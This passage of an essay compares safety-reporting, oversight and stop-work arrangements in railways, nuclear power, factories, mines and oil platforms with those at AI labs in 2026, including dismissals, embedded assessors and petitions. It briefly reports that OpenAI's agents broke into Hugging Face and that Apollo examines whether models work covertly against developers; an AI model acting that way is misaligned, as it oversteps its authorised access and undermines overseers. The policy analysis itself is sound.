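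An official interim evaluation of the first site, a large Union Pacific freight yard in North Platte, Nebraska, found that workers moved 31 percent more cars between incidents than before. Relations between workers and managers also improved. The agency later reported that certain accidents had fallen by nearly 70 percent at one demonstration site, and that disciplinary cases had also fallen.

These are better measures than the number of reports, since a system can collect thousands of reports and change nothing. They are also closer to process safety than the usual injury counts, although a slow derailment in a yard is far less serious than a catastrophe. But the most impressive figures come from single sites where managers and unions had volunteered, and those sites may have been improving anyway. Disciplinary cases fell partly because the railways had agreed not to discipline people over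 the events they reported.

None of the big freight railways was taking part in February 2023, when a freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. The following month they promised to join, but the talks dragged on because the companies wanted to keep the right to discipline workers in some cases. In January 2024 Norfolk Southern, whose train had derailed, became the first to agree, with a trial for about 1,000 workers.

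### An outside overseer at Millstone

The Millstone nuclear power station in Connecticut had a more basic problem in the 1990s, because its managers punished people for raising safety concerns at all. In 1992 George Galatis, a Millstone engineer, questioned how the plant refuelled its oldest reactor. Workers routinely moved all the hot fuel into a storage pool at once, although the plant's safety documents did not allow this as a normal practice. Galatis pressed the point inside the company, Northeast Utilities, for about three years, and when that failed he took it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

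*Time* magazine put his story on its cover in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three of Millstone's reactors were shut. A review group set up by the Commission found that the company had been intolerant of dissent for years. The group also criticized the Commission for handling the employees' complaints badly, so employees had not been able to rely on the regulator either.

In October 1996 the Commission ordered the company to write a comprehensive plan for dealing with employees' concerns and to hire an independent third party to oversee it. The company hired Little Harbor Consultants, subject to the Commission's approval. The consultants' job was to find out whether employees could raise concerns without suffering for it. They interviewed and surveyed workers, watched how managers handled complaints, and reported to both the Commission and the company. They did not run the reactors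 or decide technical disputes.

The Commission allowed one reactor to restart in the summer of 1998 and another the following year. In 1999 it ended the requirement for outside oversight because it was satisfied that conditions had improved. The consultants deserve only some of the credit, since the company had also replaced senior managers and was losing a great deal of money on idle reactors that it could not restart without the Commission's consent. An overseer whom the company could have ignored or dismissed would probably have achieved much less.

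### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, one of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni was campaigning for AI companies not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read.

The fullest account of OpenAI's firing of three employees is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. On September 1 a news site reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that showed less of its thinking. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak and suspected an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Its security staff asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their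 messages to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted app, to disappear. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

OpenAI maintains that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. In a statement that Indian Express (2026) printed in full, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what the three had described in public. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI has also alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details. The company had an obvious reason to investigate a leak about its most valuable secrets, and employers often have legal reasons to say little about people they have dismissed.

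The researchers deny leaking anything, and so does Greenblatt. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and had removed the company's secrets from it. He believes OpenAI fired the researchers "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (Associated Press, 2026).

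Wang's case is the closest to protected reporting. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting, and she says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. According to her account in Financial Express, she opened a sensitive email by mistake in September, told the executive immediately and asked again for her access to be removed. She says the company told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing the inbox, but an OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem. The research leaders also wrote that they would continue to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

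If Wang's account is complete, she lost her job after reporting an honest error. OpenAI may know of something worse, but it has not said what. The public evidence doesn't settle whether her account is complete, and nobody independent of both sides appears to have examined all the evidence. An ASAP committee can also get a case wrong, as the El Paso committee may have, but a pilot knows in advance what the program excludes, and someone on her side helps to decide the case.

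Colleagues' willingness to report depends on what they believe about the firings, and those beliefs may be far from accurate. The three fired researchers warn that colleagues are now afraid to speak up. This is a secondhand account from one side of the dispute, but the fear is plausible. In their letter to the board, which the blogger thezvi quoted, the researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. OpenAI could do this without conceding anything about its reasons for dismissing them.

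### Contracts and whistleblower law

Staff also have to consider what their contracts let them say. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's contract forbids researchers to share negative opinions of the company for the rest of their lives. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned over the company's military work, made the clause public and said she had found nothing so restrictive at any other frontier lab. OpenAI once used its former employees' shares to enforce a similar restriction. Steinhorn reported on December 1, 2026 that, after Liguori's campaign, DeepMind was looking to amend the clause retroactively. An engineer under such a clause can still report a fault to her manager, but it is riskier for her to speak publicly if the manager does nothing.

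California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, offers AI staff the most specific protection. If an employee's job includes handling the most serious safety risks, a frontier developer may not punish her for reporting concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

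New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to report serious incidents but has no whistleblower protections of its own. Staff there must rely on the state's general labour law, which protects people who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In the European Union, the AI Act extends the existing Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the act. That protection began to apply in August 2026 and can cover contractors and former staff as well as employees.

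None of this would do much for the engineer who left the network route open. Her mistake was probably not a catastrophic risk and may not have broken any law, so her report might not qualify for protection. Even if it did, her employer could still discipline her for the mistake, though not for reporting it. In California, once she had shown that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. It could cite the mistake described in her own written report. Anonymity would not help her much either if only three people could have opened the route.

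Both state laws also require companies to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A company can meet these deadlines only if the people who notice an incident tell someone.

### Could embedded assessors take the third seat?

Embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a lab with access comparable to an employee's, seem like natural candidates for the FAA inspector's role. Two labs announced such arrangements in autumn 2026, on very different terms.

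Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a six-person team from METR had started work at Anthropic. The team has company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that employees may talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

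Anthropic has given the outside evaluator METR employee-level access, and compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Unlike banks, AI labs choose who examines them, a concern that experts raised in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff, which an assessor would need to hear about mistakes that managers did not know of.

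OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models work covertly against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and can bring disputes to an independent safety committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation.

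The limits on talking to staff matter most for protected reporting. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

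These rules may be reasonable for protecting trade secrets, but they are almost the reverse of the railway system, in which the outsider hears from the worker first and removes his name before the employer sees anything. An engineer at OpenAI who wanted to tell Apollo about a mistake might have to let her employer know she was talking to Apollo. Wang, whose dismissal followed a report of this kind, has said she worries employees will be too afraid to tell the assessors what is going on. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams and picks the staff the assessors may speak to.

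By early December, Alex Meinke of Apollo had complained publicly that OpenAI was not giving the promised access and had reduced the whole assessment to part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented an initial offer while talks were continuing. He added that the assessors had access to the company's largest training run of its kind and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to judge who is right. Apollo could only negotiate or complain, whereas when an airline and a union disagree about whether to accept a report of a violation, the FAA inspector can decide.

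Even METR has much less authority at Anthropic than the inspector has. The inspector can promise a pilot that the government won't act against her, because he represents the body that would otherwise act. METR has no penalties to waive and no vote on discipline. It could more easily assess whether people who raise concerns suffer for it, as Little Harbor did at Millstone, since Anthropic has agreed that METR may publish on the company's practices. But METR would lack the regulator's order that gave Little Harbor's findings their force.

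An assessor could also take reports directly from staff, remove the names and pass on the rest, as NASA does for the railways. This requires confidentiality more than authority. The lab would have to promise in writing not to look for the person behind a report and not to punish honest errors, and it would have to agree with its staff beforehand on what counts as reckless. It would also need to settle what happens when it learns of the same mistake from its own logs, a question that divided the airlines and their pilots. This would come up constantly because labs log almost everything. Currently, the engineer who left the route open at Anthropic could tell METR about it as freely as she would tell a colleague, but METR could not promise that she would keep her job.

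## Joint safety committees and the power to stop work

An engineer who reports an open network route depends on someone else to act on the report. A joint safety committee brings together managers and workers' representatives, who are entitled to their seats, to deal with such problems. But companies and governments use the name for very different bodies.

The weakest committees are entitled only to information, such as accident figures. Others may also inspect the workplace, so they can find things management hasn't told them. An advisory committee makes recommendations, which the employer can reject. Where decisions are joint, managers need the committee's agreement on certain matters. The strongest power lets representatives stop dangerous work before any dispute about it is resolved.

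In Ontario, committees mainly advise. The legal blog First Reference explained that if a committee could not agree, a reform called Bill 160 would let either co-chair alone send the employer a written, non-binding recommendation. A Norwegian working environment committee can order the employer to take specific measures to protect life or health. If its vote is tied, the chair decides, and the employer and employee sides take turns choosing the chair.

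### Garment factories in Bangladesh

The best evidence on what safety committees achieve comes from Bangladesh. After the Rana Plaza building collapse killed more than 1,100 garment workers in 2013, the government required factories with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee. Owners resisted because they saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining, and the government did little to enforce the law. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) tested what happened when 29 foreign clothing companies, including Walmart and Gap, enforced it on their suppliers.

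The law gives each committee six to 12 members, half of them workers. Management appoints the president and the workers' representatives choose the vice president. The committee must assess the factory's risks every quarter, investigate accidents and recommend improvements, but it can't overrule the employer.

Boudreau randomly assigned 41 of 84 factories to immediate enforcement, and the other 43 went through the program after the study. Two workers and two managers from each committee received two days of training, and the committee planned the activities the law required. The Alliance, the clothing companies' joint organization, checked for six months that the committee carried them out. A factory that kept failing to send evidence risked losing all 29 customers.

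All but one of the factories already had a committee on paper, so the experiment tested the effect of strengthening weak committees. Only 15 percent of the committees had ever assessed risks. At one factory the committee consisted entirely of managers, who later told some workers to pose as members for the study.

A few months into the program, 56 percent of the strengthened committees had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15 percent of the others. Safety improved slightly, by 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how much the factories differ from one another). Workers were somewhat more likely to wear protective equipment and use machine guards. In the 62 factories with usable clinic records, about 15 percent fewer workers went to the clinic each day. If anything, recorded injuries rose, mainly minor ones, probably because people were reporting more of them. Productivity did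 not measurably fall, and Boudreau could rule out a drop of more than about 3.5 percent.

The committees made no detectable difference to the repairs meant to make the buildings safe. These repairs were often expensive, and a quarter of the factories had nearly finished them before the study began. The result is still discouraging for process safety, because a building collapse killed the people at Rana Plaza. A committee that can only recommend changes may get gloves and machine guards more easily than new structural columns.

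A few months after the close monitoring ended, the committees were still following the law better than the others, but their safety advantage had halved, and what remained might have been due to chance. The committees improved mostly in factories where managers had already been meeting regularly with workers. Elsewhere they barely improved, and in the short run workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Boudreau suggests that the program may have shown these workers that their employer was unwilling or unable to work with them.

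Some factories also misled the Alliance. It had recorded risk assessments by 13 committees that, according to the researchers, had not made any. A couple of factories had falsified the record, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. An outside body that checks a lab's committee by reading its paperwork could make the same mistake.

### Who chooses the workers' members

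Unions argue that a safety committee works better if the union chooses the workers' representatives, because it can train them and defend them if they annoy management. For years the main British evidence was a 1995 study of manufacturing by Barry Reilly and colleagues. Safety officials cited it as proof that union safety committees halve injuries, and the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, also used it in *The Union Effect*.

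The study estimated 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees where managers handled safety without consulting anyone. The estimated rate was 5.7 lower where unions chose all the worker representatives on a safety committee, and 4.9 lower where unions chose none of them. Even taken at face value, these estimates mostly support having a committee, whoever chooses its members.

Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004) repeated the analysis in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates* and could not reproduce the result. They estimated 5.1 injuries per 1,000 employees without consultation, 4.5 with a committee whose worker members were all chosen by unions, and 4.1 with a committee where unions chose none of them. These differences might have been due to chance. The original study had used 42 variables to explain injuries at only 432 workplaces. Some types of committee existed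 at just 13 of them, so classifying a few factories differently could change the findings.

When Nichols and colleagues grouped all the joint arrangements together, they found slightly fewer injuries than under management alone, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They concluded only that employers should not be left to manage safety alone. The same researchers later reanalysed the data with better statistical methods in *Trade unions, institutional mediation and industrial safety* (Tasiran, Nichols and Walters, 2007), and this time their results favoured committees with union input. Union-chosen members may therefore help, but a finding that depends on the statistical method is a weak basis for choosing one kind of committee over another.

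In Canada, the effect of joint committees seems to have depended a good deal on the attitudes of management and labour. Ontario made the committees compulsory at most larger workplaces around 1980. *The Effectiveness of Bill 70 and Joint Health and Safety Committees* (Lewchuk, Robb and Walters, 1996) compared companies' records of accidents that led to lost working time from 1976 to 1989. Accidents fell significantly where both management and labour had some sympathy for running safety together, but requiring a committee made little difference where either side resisted. This resembles the pattern in Bangladesh, and it is a problem for anyone hoping to impose a committee on a lab whose managers don't want one.

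### Stopping work offshore

A committee that meets every quarter can't help much during an emergency. On July 6, 1988, a gas leak caused an explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, and 167 men died. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping into the pipelines they shared with Piper Alpha, which made the fire worse. The manager of one of them, Claymore, was the most senior person on his platform, but he hesitated to stop production without his superiors' approval. He consulted the company's office onshore and did not shut down production for about an hour.

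Under a Norwegian law of 1977, workers elect safety delegates, who may halt a job if it puts life or health in immediate danger and the danger cannot be averted any other way. The delegate must tell the employer at once, and a government inspector then decides whether work may resume. The delegate is not liable for the company's losses, an important protection when an idle drilling rig can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day.

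British offshore workers had no legal right to safety representatives until 1989. Regulations introduced after the Piper Alpha disaster allowed them to elect representatives who can inspect the platform, investigate accidents and take complaints to its manager. A representative who thinks a job is about to kill someone can demand that the manager stop it, but can't order a halt. Unions have the right to appoint safety representatives at unionized workplaces onshore, but not offshore.

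It is hard to tell whether the Norwegian power to stop work prevents disasters, because disasters are rare and the two countries differ in many other ways. It can't prevent those caused by hazards that nobody has noticed. In 1980 the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform that housed oil workers in the Norwegian sector, capsized after an undetected crack broke one of its braces, and 123 people died.

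Delegates rarely use the power. Sweden has about 100,000 safety representatives with a similar right, and they halt work roughly 100 to 200 times in a typical year. The number could be low because the threat of a stoppage gives managers a reason to fix problems first. It could also be low because representatives are afraid to act. They may be unsure that the danger is serious enough, and their colleagues may resent the lost time. Temporary workers have more to fear. In the British sector after Piper Alpha, contractors worried that anyone who complained would be marked "NRB", for "not required back".

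Many companies now tell every worker, not only elected delegates, to stop work that looks unsafe. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had this authority in 2010. In a survey of the crew a few weeks before the rig exploded and killed 11 people, only about half of those questioned said they could report risky behaviour without reprisal. On the day of the explosion, a pressure test indicated that the well was not sealed, but the crew accepted a mistaken explanation for the readings and carried on. Fear does not seem to have been the main problem that day, because the crew thought the job was going well and saw no reason to stop it. Similarly, on June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff correctly traced an alarm to a test and advised that the test need not stop.

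### A refinery fire and California's rules

A fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, on August 6, 2012, shows how stop-work authority can fail even when workers can see the danger. Workers found a leak in a pipe carrying hot oil and tried to locate its source and repair it without shutting the unit down. The pipe, thinned by corrosion, broke open. A cloud of vapour engulfed 19 employees, all of whom survived, and about 15,000 people in the area sought medical treatment after the fire. Over the previous decade, Chevron's staff had repeatedly recommended inspecting or replacing such piping, but the company had not followed their advice.

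Every employee at the Richmond refinery had the authority to stop work. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the fire, noted that surveys there had found staff less willing to use that authority in 2010 than in 2008. The board suggested that such programs fail because people may think someone more senior should decide, may not want to delay the work, or may fear punishment.

In 2017 California adopted refinery rules that address some of these problems. Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably lead to death or serious injury. Anyone may also recommend shutting down a process because of a hazard, and the operator in charge of the unit has the authority to shut it down. This is more useful than telling thousands of people they can all stop the plant, because a worried maintenance worker knows whom to ask and the operator knows the decision is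 hers.

Workers must also take part in analysing hazards, investigating accidents and planning changes to equipment, and where there is a union, it may choose their representatives. If a team doing this work recommends a safety measure, the refinery may reject it only for certain reasons, which it must put in writing. For example, it may show that the team got its facts wrong or that the measure is infeasible, but it can't call a measure infeasible just because of the cost. The teams therefore have more power than an ordinary advisory committee, but less than a committee that makes decisions jointly with management.

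Major accidents are too rare for a few years' record to show whether the rules have prevented any. California refineries have had serious fires since the rules were introduced, including two in 2025 at Martinez and El Segundo.

### Who reviews risk at AI labs

The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, recommends that joint safety committees, like those used in factories, have equal numbers of worker and employer representatives, and that workers elect their own. Frontier labs have internal bodies that review the risks of their models, but none appears to be a joint committee of this kind.

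OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, that recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group and can approve or reject its recommendations, so the group's role is only advisory. A committee of the board oversees leadership's decisions.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it complies with new laws. The Safety Advisory Group, the executives and a few senior officials, such as the general counsel and the heads of safety and preparedness, may propose changes to the framework. Ordinary employees appear in it mainly as a source of information. It lists "employee escalation" as one of several ways the company may learn of an incident, along with automated monitoring, user complaints and calls from the press. The framework reserves no seats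 for staff and gives them no general right to halt a training run.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing a run comes closer to stop-work authority, but it applies only after a monitor raises an alert. An engineer worried about something the monitors missed still has to persuade someone else to pause the run.

At Anthropic, one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is responsible for carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on the risks of its models. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions of the policy, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and staff could report breaches anonymously. The company appoints the officer, who can stand up to a commercial team more easily than a junior engineer can but does not represent the staff.

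Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by senior managers, and an AGI Safety Council, led by company co-founder Shane Legg. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) Under the company's safety framework, both may review its plans for dealing with a dangerous model. The company has no public rule on whether ordinary staff can sit on them, and neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has a published rule that lets any employee halt a training run. An engineer at any of these labs may be able to stop her own run in seconds, but she has no known right to do so against her manager's wishes and keep her job.

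### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed safeguards. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Senior staff in other teams took over its work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The company called the change streamlining, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

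OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. A spokesperson told ETV Bharat that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The two sides seem to disagree mostly about what to call the change. It is undisputed that leaders in separate areas now do the work, as TNW noted in an update to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

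The article also makes a fair case for the new arrangement. A central team can end up filing warnings and forgetting them, and its members may know less about a model than the people building it. Someone at OpenAI could evidently still hold a model back after the reported break-up. In early August, the company slowed the development of its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached the level OpenAI classes as critical.

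Critics reply that no single team can now see all the risks, and that the people who judge a model's danger work alongside those who want to release it. In July, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that a single executive would take charge of both research and safety. OpenAI had also dissolved two earlier safety teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness. TNW argues that a central team is easier to hold responsible because regulators and staff know who made the decision.

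The staff changes may matter as much as the structure. Dylan Scandinaro had run Preparedness for only about five months before he moved to work on AI that improves itself. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July, as did Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. An engineer who had learned to trust one of them with bad news had to start again with someone else. But the Preparedness team never gave ordinary staff a vote or a right to halt anything, so they did not lose a share in decisions when it was broken up.

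### An American law against company committees

An American lab that wanted to give staff a vote would have to comply with section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which forbids an employer to dominate, interfere with or support a "labor organization". Congress wrote this rule because many companies in the early 1930s had set up staff committees that they controlled to keep independent unions out. The Act's definition of a labor organization includes not only unions but any committee in which employees take part and which exists, even partly, to deal with the employer over grievances, pay, hours or conditions of work.

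The case of Electromation, a non-union maker of electrical parts in Indiana, shows how broad this was. In 1989, after employees complained about changes to their pay and attendance bonuses, the company set up five "action committees" of workers and managers on matters such as absenteeism, smoking and bonuses. Management chose the topics and the number of workers on the committees. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled in 1992 that the committees were illegal, and a federal appeals court agreed two years later. They were illegal whether or not the company had intended to keep a union out.

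In 1993 the Board applied the same reasoning to safety committees at a DuPont chemical plant in New Jersey. It said that a committee "deals with" an employer if it keeps making proposals that managers accept or reject. A committee that only shares information or collects ideas is allowed, and the Board did not object to conferences where DuPont asked employees for safety suggestions.

This law probably does not apply to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because its members are leaders and the act does not count managers and supervisors as employees. A committee of ordinary engineers that regularly advised executives would meet two parts of the definition, because employees would take part and management would respond to their proposals. Its legality would then depend mainly on what it discussed. If it discussed only whether a model could help someone make a weapon, the lab could argue that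 the committee dealt with product safety rather than working conditions.

The committee would find it hard to keep to that subject, because its members would soon want to discuss whether engineers have enough time to run the tests, who must answer alarms at night, and whether someone who halts a run can be punished for it. These are all working conditions, and the last may also be a grievance. They are also the matters on which engineers most need a say if they are to follow the procedures. If anyone complained, the Board could order the lab to dissolve the committee, though the act does not provide for fines.

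A lab might reduce its legal risk by giving the committee more power. In a 2001 case about a Crown Cork & Seal can factory in Texas, the National Labor Relations Board allowed employee committees that handled production, safety and discipline because the company had delegated real authority to them. Production teams could even stop the line. The Board reasoned that these committees were not "dealing with" management because, within their areas, they were doing management's job. A committee of engineers that could halt a training run might be legal for the same reason, but the lab would need to show that executives did not routinely review the committee's decisions.

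The lab could also bargain with a union that staff had chosen, since a union independent of the company can agree to a joint committee. The American act does not cover Google DeepMind's staff in London. British law requires employers to consult workers about health and safety, but only about risks to people at work, so it would not require the company to consult anyone about releasing a model.

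## Unions, petitions and refusal to work

Managers can reject a committee's advice, but they find it harder to ignore engineers who might all stop work on the same day. Engineers at an AI lab could organize for two purposes that people often confuse. One is to make it easier for staff to follow safety procedures, for example by winning protection for anyone who admits a mistake. The other is to make management keep its commitments, such as a promise to test a model fully before releasing it.

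Stopping executives from weakening safety procedures does not get staff to cooperate with them, or vice versa. If executives cut a four-day release test to two days, a threat to strike might restore the lost time, but it wouldn't make anyone run the test more carefully. A rule against firing people for honest errors might bring in more reports of mistakes, but the test would still be two days long.

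### Safety in union coal mines

The United Mine Workers of America has campaigned for safer mines since 1890. At the mines it represents, safety committees make their own inspections, accompany government inspectors and train miners. In extreme cases they can shut down a dangerous part of the mine, a power the union won through collective bargaining. Yet most studies of American coal mines in the 1970s found that unionized mines reported no fewer injuries than non-union mines, and some found that they reported more.

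Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, re-examined the question using records from 2,645 underground mines that produced bituminous coal between 1993 and 2010. She compared injuries per hour worked at union and nonunion mines, adjusting for factors such as size, age, productivity, location and past safety record. She also sorted injuries by how easily they go unreported. Deaths are very hard to hide, and so are what she calls traumatic injuries, such as fractures, burns and amputations. A strained back is much easier to overlook or blame on something outside work. If nonunion miners are afraid to report injuries, union mines should compare best with nonunion mines on deaths and worst on strains.

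The results fit this pattern. In every version of the analysis, union mines had more than 50 percent fewer deaths and more than 20 percent fewer traumatic injuries than similar nonunion mines. Allowing for chance, Morantz put the difference at 29 to 83 percent for deaths and 14 to 32 percent for traumatic injuries. The range for deaths is wide because there were only 353 deaths, 75 of them at union mines. Union mines reported over 25 percent more injuries of other kinds, which are mostly less serious.

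That last result may be the most relevant to AI labs, because it probably reflects how willing people are to report problems. A unionized miner has less to fear from telling his supervisor that he hurt his back. Morantz notes that the result could also reflect some unions encouraging exaggerated claims.

The comparison could mislead in other ways. Union miners may be more experienced and better paid, and Morantz had no figures on either for individual mines. She also couldn't learn much from mines that gained or lost a union, because only about 6 percent did, often during an upheaval such as a change of owner. On the other hand, miners probably have more reason to form a union where the work is especially dangerous, which would make unions look less effective than they are.

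Older studies may have found no safety benefit from unions partly because their data were poor. The national system for reporting accidents was weak before 1978, and nonunion mines may have left out many injuries. Some samples were also small, and one well-known study covered 213 mines in a single region for a single year. But when Morantz applied methods like those of the older research to her own data, the results resembled her main findings, so crude methods do not fully explain the difference. Unions may also have had little effect on safety at the time, since coal miners struck so often in the 1970s that unions and managers may have been unable to cooperate on it. Even in Morantz's data, the gap in traumatic injuries between union and nonunion mines was small until the late 1990s, and it appeared mainly at larger mines.

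Research on other industries is also mixed. In 2015, Alejandro Donado analyzed a survey that had followed individual Americans for years and found that unionized workers had more nonfatal injuries than nonunion workers. Workers reported their injuries to an interviewer rather than their boss, so it is less convincing to explain the difference by nonunion workers hiding injuries out of fear. Union members may do more dangerous jobs, or be quicker to recognize an injury as work-related.

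Ling Li, Shawn Rohlin and Perry Singleton tracked American manufacturing plants before and after their workers voted on whether to unionize. Government inspections rose before the vote, almost entirely because employees had complained, and fell soon after it. Injury rates were fairly steady before the vote and began to decline afterward. The timing suggests that organizing made the plants safer, although managers facing angry workers and frequent inspections might have improved safety anyway.

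These studies offer little evidence about disasters. The worst one of the period, a 2010 explosion that killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch in West Virginia, happened at a nonunion mine where managers had hidden hazards from inspectors. But explosions at a union mine in Alabama had killed 13 men in 2001. The studies also don't separate the two purposes of organizing. The miners' safety committees both pressed managers to remove hazards and taught miners to work carefully, and Morantz could not tell which saved more lives.

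### Petitions and resignations at AI labs

In late July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a petition. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to set the pace of automated AI research.

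Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories included several executives, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the petition asked for preparations and not for an immediate slowdown, so people could sign without agreeing on how urgent the danger was. It also asked nothing of the companies, so a chief executive could sign it and then start a larger training run without breaking his word.

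The petition may still have helped staff speak up. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at a rival, wrote that he signed partly because it helped establish "common knowledge" of the possible need for coordination. An engineer who thought she was the only one on her team who was worried could now check whether her colleagues had signed.

A single resignation in September got a stronger response. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic on September 8 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he quit two months before any of his equity would have vested. That made it harder to accuse him of exaggerating the company's power to promote its stock. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he urged other researchers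 to "call for different conditions" and suggested agreements between rival labs on the pace of their work or a temporary ban on some advances.

Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. A New York Times article reprinted in the Irish Times describes these promises and the obstacles to them: Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, Chinese competitors were close behind, and both companies feared that an agreement to slow down might break antitrust law. Altman's offer also depended on his rivals slowing down, so if they did not, he could keep his word without doing so either.

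Two days after Coxon resigned, a former OpenAI employee, Pamela Mishkin, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. The group aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Management had made more of these commitments by then.

OpenAI's staff had already won a smaller concession over politics. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections) that opposes strict state regulation of AI. In May, employees pressed OpenAI's head of global affairs to explain the company's links to the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On June 1, OpenAI said the Brockmans were acting "in a personal capacity", as Gizmodo reported. Another executive had given staff a preview of this statement,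 according to *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026).

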